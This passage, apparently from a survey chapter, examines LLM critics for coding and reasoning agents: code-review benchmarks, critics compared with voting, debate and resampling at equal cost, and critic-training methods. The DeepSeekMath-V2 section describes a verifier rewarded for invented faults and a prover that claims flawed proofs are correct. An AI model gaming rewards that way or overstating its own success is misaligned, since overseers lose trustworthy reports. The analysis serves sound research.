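A critic that evaluates only finished work cannot disrupt the agent while it is working. Many entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards, including systems from IBM and OpenHands described in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), use such a critic to choose among several candidate patches. But a leaderboard score measures the whole system, so it does not show how much the critic contributed.

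*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests selection separately from patch writing. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote one patch for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked one of the three for each issue. The selected patches resolved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for Claude's patches alone, a difference of seven issues. Random selection would have resolved 76.1% and perfect selection 84.4%, so the critic achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random selection.

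A critic that could run the code might have chosen better, but running code also has drawbacks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that it requires setting up each repository, and that the tests may not distinguish well between patches. A critic that only reads the patches takes fewer resources, but the patches' style can bias its judgment.

### Automated code review

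Code review tools are the most widely used critics of this kind. They comment on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) before anyone merges them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 past pull requests in 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. The review agent could explore the whole repository, and nobody told it that there was a bug.

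| Model | Bug in the first comment | Bug in the first five comments | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.3% | 33.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the share of known bugs found rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 within five months. But Opus 5 also wrote almost three times as many comments. If only the first comment counts, the rise is from 36.2% to 42.3%. The benchmark does not count false alarms, so we don't know how many of the additional comments were worth reading.

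The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Some accepted misleading change descriptions or code comments, a risk whenever a critic reads the author's account of the work. On 800 further tasks from two large proprietary repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explains only a fifth of the drop.

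By the paper's calculation, human reviewers catch 50% of the bugs alone and would catch 82.1% together with Opus 5. Both figures depend on the benchmark's design, which ensured that human reviewers had found exactly half of the bugs. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half. The benchmark leaves out bugs that people never noticed, so it can't show how agents and people compare overall.

It also provides little evidence of how well a model reviews its own patches. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, many from before coding agents existed, so the review agents were mostly judging code they hadn't written. Khullar and colleagues found little bias in that situation.

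*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found false alarms among 269 of ChatGPT's review comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. Of these, 115 (43%) were meaningful, 68 (25%) were not, and 86 (32%) were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. In one comment, ChatGPT warned of duplicate log messages, but the two messages were in different branches of the code and could never appear together. The share of bad comments among all of ChatGPT's comments must be lower, because the 269 exclude those that agreed with a human reviewer's.

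Companies more often report how many comments developers act on. At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). For Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines, *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) estimates the rate at about 40%. The two tools check for different things, so the rates do not show which is better. Developers can also resolve a comment without fixing the fault, either by closing the discussion or by making a change that leaves the fault in place.

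Yang and colleagues summarise two studies of how automated reviews affect human code review. In a controlled experiment, the automated reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. A person can ignore a bad comment, but an agent that revises its work after every comment may damage correct code. Opera's audits are meant to prevent this.

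### What the positive cases share

In the cases where a critic clearly helped, the actor made many mistakes but could fix them once they were pointed out. Claude Sonnet 4 failed about 40% of the τ-bench tasks, and the actors tested by Gandhi and colleagues failed most of theirs. The benefit disappeared at both extremes, with Qwen3.5-9B on DeepSWE and with Opus 4.6 on tasks it could already do reliably.

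The critics also gave reasons specific enough to act on. Jiang and colleagues' critic could name the policy that an action would break, and Opera's had to cite evidence and state how to check the repair. Vasudev and colleagues' critic, the clearest failure, gave no reasons. This comparison is only suggestive, because their experiment and the two coding experiments also differ in tasks, actors and critics.

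Most of the successful harnesses limited when a critique could reach the actor. Amazon's harness calls the critic only before important actions, while Opera's uses audits to filter critiques and allows the critic to stay silent. The audits have the strongest evidence because they are the only one of these limits tested by removing it and keeping the rest of the system the same.

Outside information seems to help a critic but is not essential. Anthropic's evaluator could use the finished application, while Amazon's critic had no information that the actor lacked. Amazon's critic did have a narrower task, because it only had to compare one action with a written policy while the actor was also managing the conversation.

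Adding a critic usually raises the cost of each task. Gandhi and colleagues' trained 8B critic, however, lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's total cost per issue from $0.08 to $0.03, because the actor needed fewer steps. Using Opus 4.6 as the critic raised Qwen3-32B's cost from $0.05 to $0.28.

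## A critic or more attempts: comparisons at equal cost

A higher success rate does not by itself justify a critic, because the same money could have paid for more attempts by the actor. The refund agent and its critic used four model calls. The harness could instead have used those calls to have the actor propose the refund four times, then taken the most common amount. If the actor usually reads the order correctly, this would probably have fixed the error. If it makes the same mistake three times out of four, the most common amount would still have been the wrong one, €134.

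### Other uses of the same budget

There are three main alternatives to using a critic. Self-consistency samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. Best-of-n also samples several answers, but uses a test or a scoring model to pick one. A longer reasoning budget lets the actor think more before giving a single answer.

Suppose a budget covers three equally priced calls, and the actor is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that a critique followed by a revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong.

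| Use of the three calls | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Draft, critique, revision | 69.0% |
| Three attempts and a vote, if all wrong answers are the same | 64.8% |
| Three attempts and a vote, if all wrong answers differ | 74.4% |
| Three attempts and a test that passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones | 81.5% |
| Three attempts and a perfect test | 93.6% |

Whether the critic beats the vote depends on how often the actor repeats the same mistake across attempts. A good test beats both, but many tasks don't have one, and the table does not count the compute needed to run it. The table omits longer reasoning because its effect can't be calculated from these rates.

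The figures for repeated attempts are also optimistic, because they assume that every task is equally hard. Llama-3-8B solves competition problems from MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's actual success rates. This figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model helps only if it does better on the problems where the first one fails, and Gemma-7B mostly struggles with the same ones.

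### Voting against written verification

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared self-consistency with a critic that writes out its reasoning before it scores a solution. The same model, or a version of it trained for checking, plays both roles. The critic checks each solution several times, and the solution with the highest average score wins. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost is

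C = S(1 + λV)

The trained critics' checks were about twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2). A budget of 65 units is therefore enough for a vote over 65 solutions, 13 solutions checked twice each, or 5 solutions checked six times each. At 32 checks per solution, the number that usually gave good results, it is enough for only one solution, so there are no alternatives to choose from.

Earlier comparisons gave voting and the critic the same number of solutions, which made the critic look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, the critic matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the computation used for the checks, voting did better at low compute budgets for every model they tested. The table gives the critic's computation as a multiple of what voting needed.

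| Model and test | To match voting's best score | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained critic, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained critic, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained critic, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained critic, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained critic, GPQA | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
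| QwQ-32B, untrained critic, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions per problem. The critic therefore matched voting with roughly the compute needed to generate 1,000 solutions, and reached its 3.8% gain with roughly the compute for 16,000. Few applications could justify that much compute for one maths problem. Some of the gains also amount to very few problems, since the tests used only 128 from MATH and 64 from GPQA.

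The critic was most useful on hard problems, where a right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. The trained Llama 3.1 8B critic needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the untrained one needed to reach the same score. Better critics could therefore lower the break-even budget.

When there is enough compute to generate more solutions and also check them, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks. In their fit for Llama 3.1 8B, the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks. Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule along with other fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model. Each rule scored at least 2.5 percentage points below the best split of the compute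 in at least one setting. Choosing the split by testing on a small set of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best in every setting.

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, so it already does some checking before it answers. It had up to 32,768 tokens for each solution and each check, and voting still did better at low compute budgets. But Singhi and colleagues did not test whether a longer limit for one solution would have been a better use of the compute. They also counted the tokens the model writes but not those it reads. They left response time to later work, although independent attempts can run at the same time, whereas a revision has to wait for the critique.

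### Voting against debate

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote decides at the end. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote on the first answers. They used five copies of the same model and seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. These are the average scores when every agent reads every other agent's answer:

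| Method | Calls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate scored lower than the vote despite using three to six times as many calls. For Qwen, though, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

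Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent hears an answer from another agent with the same beliefs and adds a ball of that colour. With probability 0.6, the share of right balls rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The expected share is

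0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Debate can move individual agents towards or away from the truth, but on average it moves them nowhere, and only the vote improves the result.

The model includes how many agents give each answer but not their arguments. It therefore excludes by assumption the main benefit a debate might have, which is that sound arguments persuade more often than faulty ones. The experiments provide better evidence. The agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so they apparently did not find right answers much more persuasive than wrong ones.

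When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, five rounds of debate reached 82.9% with Qwen. Using the answer key is impossible in practice, as with the oracle in the self-correction experiments. A realistic substitute, in which an agent keeps any answer that agrees with the majority, reached about 76%, just below the plain vote. Giving the agents different roles lowered the score of two rounds of debate on grade-school maths from 88.7% to 80.3%, while the vote stayed at about 94%. On medical questions, however, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% with two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote.

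### Revising solutions or sampling new ones

Bilal and colleagues report the opposite result for revision. A vote over eight solutions, each revised in four rounds, beat a vote over eight unrevised ones for all four models, averaged over five sets of maths problems:

| Model | Vote over eight | Eight, each revised four times | Extra computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 728 |
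| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 2,624 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 2,184 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 3,257 |

With the same number of solutions, the plain vote takes 8 calls and the revised version takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104, because each of the four rounds needs three calls per solution. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report the gain per unit of extra computation, counting both tokens read and tokens written. By that measure, the smallest model gained the most from revision, at 17.1 points per 1,000 trillion operations, compared with 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

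The vote's total computation is not reported alongside these gains, but the differences between methods allow an estimate. If eight sampled solutions use eight times as much computation as one ordinary answer, revision used about 6 times as much computation as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 34 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gain per extra unit of computation does not show what a larger vote would have achieved with as much computation as revision used.

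Bilal and colleagues argue that more samples mostly repeat the same ideas. On the AIME 2024 problems, they counted about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning among two samples and only 2.5 among 32. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of voting over Llama-3-8B's solutions to MATH problems levels off near 43%, although with enough samples at least one solution is right for 98% of the problems. But Singhi and colleagues found that voting with Llama 3.1 8B improved up to about 128 solutions, so eight solutions are probably too few for a fair test of voting.

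The right comparison would be a vote over as many solutions as can be generated with the number of calls the revision method uses. A version of the revision method that uses fewer calls might also do well in that comparison. On one of the test sets, Ministral-8B scored 42.5% with eight solutions revised four times, and it scored the same with five solutions revised three times, which takes only 50 calls.

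### What a fallible test does to repeated attempts

With a test, the harness can keep sampling attempts and submit the first one that passes. This stops helping once most of the passing answers on the remaining tasks are wrong. Suppose an actor faces 100 tasks. On the 70 easy ones, each attempt is right 80% of the time, and the test catches every error. On the 30 hard ones, each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but still passing.

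| Attempts allowed | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 3.4 | 66.9 |
| 10 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 76.0 | 23.9 | 52.1 |

More attempts never reduce the number of right answers, so they look harmless if only the success rate counts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is three attempts. Beyond that limit, nearly all the easy tasks are done, and the extra attempts go to the hard ones, where four out of five answers that pass are wrong.

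Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They sampled at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval, used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, and then checked the chosen solutions with a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

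When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. Including the cost of generating the attempts would lower these limits further. Some other models accumulated wrong programs much more slowly, and more attempts remained worthwhile for them.

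The same problem limits how far a cheap model can make up for its weakness with more attempts. If 80% of its programs that pass the tests are right, and a stronger model is right 85% of the time on the first try, the cheap model cannot match the stronger one however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt score even with unlimited attempts. People wrote the tests in this experiment, so the results may differ when a model writes its own.

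In October 2026, Iyengar reported similar results on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. He finds that the false acceptance rate b, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the strength of the actor. Stroebl and colleagues' main charts show a false-positive rate that falls as the actor gets stronger, but that rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong, so the two findings need not conflict.

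Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a weak actor is right 30% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Then 32% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong actor is right 90% of the time and half of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. Presumably a strong actor's mistakes are subtler, so the tests catch a smaller share of them.

A fallible test lowers the success rate only slightly when the number of attempts is small. Iyengar proves that the loss is at most N × b for N attempts, compared with a test that never passes a wrong answer. With b = 0.01 and five attempts, the loss is at most five percentage points.

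### Teams of agents with and without a checker

Extra attempts can also come from a team that divides the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members discuss the work with each other. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and discussion.

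| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | about 62% | 66.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Teams of agents did well on financial analysis because they could look into regulation, company filings and news in parallel. But crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

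On software issues from SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, in relative terms, the independent team scored 2% higher than a single agent and the centralised team scored 19% lower. Each result comes from only 20 tasks per model and team, so small differences are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams usually stop improving on a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This resembles the break-even condition for critics, but it is a loose rule. The decentralised team did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On held-out data, their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations.

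In the study's best-known figures, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator's checks. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the agents' runs, of how much extra work failed coordination caused. They are not ratios of failure rates; a team's failure rate was typically only 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

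On the Minecraft tasks, that ratio is 1.9 for the independent team and 1.7 for the centralised one. On financial analysis, it is about 0.7 and 0.6, so both teams failed less often than one agent. The difference between the two teams doesn't isolate the value of checking either, because the coordinator also divides up the work. The independent team is also a weak baseline because it neither votes nor picks the best output.

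The comparison matched the maximum number of steps, but actual resource use differed. Kim and colleagues report overheads relative to a single agent that range from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones. This strengthens the negative results, because the teams did worse than the single agent while using more resources. The gains on financial analysis are harder to interpret, since the extra resources may account for part of them.

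### Work without a common answer

Self-consistency takes a vote among answers, so it needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good summaries, patches or applications will almost never be identical. When Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summaries, they could not hold a vote, so they tracked the best agent in each round instead. The overlap between that agent's summaries and the reference summaries barely changed across rounds.

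Sometimes a harness can create a common answer to vote on. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping texts with similar meanings. A harness can also run several programs on the same inputs and keep one whose outputs agree with most of the others. In a long task, it can hold a vote on single decisions, such as the amount of a refund, though not on the whole conversation.

Without a reliable test, the alternative to a critic that asks for revisions is best-of-n, where the actor makes several attempts and another critic chooses the best. That critic has its own false acceptance rate. The actor may also get only one attempt, as in customer service, where a customer will not repeat the same conversation five times.

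Checking can also take less compute relative to an attempt on long agent tasks than in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, where a check was as long as the solution or twice as long. If an agent needs 100 calls to build an application, a review might take 10 and the repairs 20. The critic then adds 30% to the number of calls, while a second attempt adds 100% and may contain the same fault. This advantage disappears if reviews and repairs go on for many rounds. Anthropic's harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, so a fair comparison would have been with the best of about 20 single-agent builds rather than one.

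## Training a critic

Singhi and colleagues found that a trained critic can match an untrained one using a fraction of the compute. But training requires a signal that separates good critiques from bad ones, and every available signal has its own weakness.

| Training signal | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that people marked in real work | agreement with the markers | people miss subtle faults, so a critic that finds one may lose reward |
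| Faults that people planted | finding the planted fault | an actor's own mistakes may look different |
| Known outcomes or solutions | judging whether the work is right, or leads towards the solution | the critic can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason |
| The actor's result after reading the critique | critiques that lead to success | the critic may simply supply the answer, or a good critique may fail because the actor ignores it |

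### Planted bugs: CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Its critiques were meant for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, not for an actor. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for not simply asking people to rate critiques of ordinary answers. Many of those answers contain no serious fault, and raters can't easily tell whether a critique has missed something if nobody knows what is wrong with the program.

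In "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", paid contractors edited subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and the critic was trained with PPO to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

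Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's natural mistakes. Part of the difference may be because the natural mistakes were all ones a human rater had already noticed. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they wrote fewer comments than the models.

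Training on planted bugs still helped critics find natural ones. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds of bug, although GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison.

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

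reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 1.5 and comments on four. With λ = 0.1 added per passage, the first ranks higher, with a total of 2.2 against 1.9. With λ = 0.5, the second ranks higher, with 3.5 against 3.0.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. An agent's loop usually has no person to filter the critique.

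### Right scores for the wrong reasons: DeepSeekMath-V2

A critic can also learn to invent faults because its training rewards them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a critic for mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. Experts graded proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the faults it found and gave its own grade s′. If the expert's grade was s, it earned

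1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it assumes the claim it should prove. A verifier still earns the full reward of 1 if it misses this flaw, objects instead to a valid division in the third line, and gives the proof 0. An actor that follows this critique will rewrite the division and keep the circular argument.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model to do the same. This meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Its own grade m multiplies the reward:

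(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

In the example, m would be 0 and the verifier would receive no reward. With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures come from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so new grades from experts would be stronger evidence.

The prover, which writes the proofs, had a related problem. When it wrote a proof and judged it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. (This resembles the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.) So the researchers rewarded the prover for judging itself accurately:

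reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof's grade, and the self-assessment earns the same kind of reward as the verifier's own analyses. If the self-assessment is otherwise sound (m = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for falsely claiming success, and a much higher reward for a valid proof than for either. It can therefore get the most reward by finding and fixing its own faults before it submits. However, "accurate" here means in agreement with the verifier, so a fault that the verifier misses does not lower the prover's reward.

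As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade passed this check, the proof received that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1, meaning correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. They report that its grades agreed well with experts' judgments, but a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if every analysis missed its faults.

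The final model can act as both actor and critic. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded its proofs.

To achieve these scores, the system wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that the whole system works on difficult proofs, but they don't include a comparison with a prover trained without the meta-verifier.

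### Learning from known solutions: Critique-Guided Improvement

For an agent that acts in an environment, a known solution can replace an expert's marks. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such solutions in a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. At each step, the actor proposes five actions. The critic comments on whether each action is allowed, contributes to the task and avoids wasted steps, then grades it and suggests a revision. The actor reads all five critiques before choosing its final action.

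To create training data, GPT-4o wrote critiques with a correct solution in view and instructions not to mention it. The researchers kept only the critiques from episodes in which the actor went on to succeed. They then trained Llama 3 8B to imitate them by maximising

ln P(critique | task, history, proposed action)

The trained critic no longer sees the solution, so it has to infer from the situation what GPT-4o could look up.

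Yang and colleagues tested it in three text environments: WebShop; ScienceWorld, which simulates elementary science experiments; and TextCraft, which uses Minecraft recipes. The actor was also Llama 3 8B, either as released or after training on correct solutions. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Critic | Actor as released | Actor trained on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
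| The actor itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| A trained model that only scores actions | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The small critic beat GPT-4o with both actors, but it had trained on thousands of critiques from these same environments, which probably taught it a lot about what works there. Yang and colleagues write that they took 350 training tasks from ScienceWorld's test set, so some of them may overlap with the 200 tasks used for evaluation.

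Filtering by success can also leave useless critiques in the training data, because the actor might have succeeded without them. GPT-4o may have criticised valid alternatives, because it compared each action with one known solution.

The critic raised the untrained actor's score by 49 points but the trained actor's by only 11. With the critic, the untrained actor scored higher than the trained one on ScienceWorld, 68.5 to 55.9. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on solutions made the actor worse at using critiques.

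The researchers therefore trained the actor on successful episodes in which the critic had guided it. After three rounds, the average score reached 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an actor trained on its own successes without a critic. All of the gain came from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, while the WebShop score was two points lower. Leaving out the examples that paired a critique with the action that followed it lowered the first-round average from 68.5 to 50.4.

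This critic requires a lot of computation at run time, since each step takes 11 model calls for five proposals, five critiques and a final action. The experiments do not show how well the actor would perform alone with the same number of calls.

### Rewarding the actor's next answer: ACC-Collab

Critique-Guided Improvement keeps every critique from a successful episode. A stricter test is whether this particular critique made success more likely. Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *ACC-Collab*, built such a test for actors and critics that discuss a question over several rounds. The value of a response z, from either of them, is

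r(z) = P(the actor's last answer is right | the discussion up to and including z)

They estimate this by simulating one more round several times and counting the right answers.

A weak model rarely writes a good critique by chance, so the researchers generate three versions of each critique: an ordinary one, one with the right answer in the prompt and one with a wrong answer in the prompt. Suppose the actor answers correctly in 3 of 10 simulations after the ordinary critique and in 8 of 10 after the right-answer critique. The difference of 0.5 is large, so the researchers keep the pair as a training example and mark the right-answer critique as better. They discard pairs whose difference is below a threshold. They compare the ordinary and wrong-answer critiques in the same way, but mark the ordinary one as better.

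Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains directly on these pairs, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The critic trains first, against a fixed actor, and the actor then trains against the new critic.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions, including BoolQ and MMLU, with a discussion of five rounds. They also paired each trained model with an untrained partner. These are unweighted averages of their results over the five sets:

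| Base model | Four untrained models in debate | Only the critic trained | Only the actor trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

Training only the actor gave most or all of the gain, and training the critic as well added at most 1.2 points. Training only the critic gave most of the gain for Mistral, but about half for the other two models. A second round of training raised Mistral to 78.5% but barely changed the other two. Gemma 2's score on MMLU fell from 57.8% to 51.0%, a loss that isn't visible in the averages.

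Some of the improvement does not come from criticism. On BoolQ, the trained actor was already more accurate in its first answer, before reading any critique. The table also doesn't include an untrained actor and critic for comparison, because the baseline is a debate among four equal models.

According to Estornell and colleagues, untrained critics were too agreeable, while trained ones disagreed more readily and in more detail. But a critic can earn this reward either by identifying the mistake or by solving the question itself and telling the actor what to write. Supplying the answer raises accuracy just as well on multiple-choice questions, but it would help little on tasks the critic cannot solve alone.

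### Action values from predicted futures: LAC

On a long task, simulating the rest of the work after every critique would be slow. A model can instead predict what is likely to happen. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, use such predictions in a framework called LAC. The actor proposes several actions, and the model predicts the events that would follow each one and reasons briefly about them. The critic's value for an action is then

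Q(a) = ln [P(positive word) / P(negative word)]

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to words that mean success or failure. Dong and colleagues found that asking the model directly for a number can be unstable and depends heavily on the instructions and examples.

The harness uses these values to adjust the actor's probabilities π:

new π(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(α × Q(a))

This formula gives the highest average Q for a limited departure from the actor's original probabilities, and α sets how much the critic counts. Suppose the refund agent gives €134 a probability of 0.6 and €89 a probability of 0.4. The critic estimates that €134 is half as likely to succeed as to fail, and that €89 is three times as likely to succeed as to fail. With α = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the probability of €89 rises to 80%. With α = 0.2, €134 stays slightly ahead at 51%.

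LAC improves the actor's choice without a gradient update, but only for the current decision. Dong and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, WebShop and BabyAI-Text, the last of which has an agent move through a grid using simple commands. LAC consistently beat earlier methods that plan by simulating the future, and on several difficult tasks, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using LAC beat GPT-4 without a critic. However, the comparison with GPT-4 did not hold the number of model calls equal. LAC also depends on the model's predictions. For example, if the model predicts that the bank will stop a wrong refund, it will give that refund a high value.

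### Critiques from predicted futures: Natural Language Actor-Critic

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic to make its predictions in words. Their method otherwise follows the reinforcement-learning update from the first section, in which a critic compares an earlier prediction with a later one.

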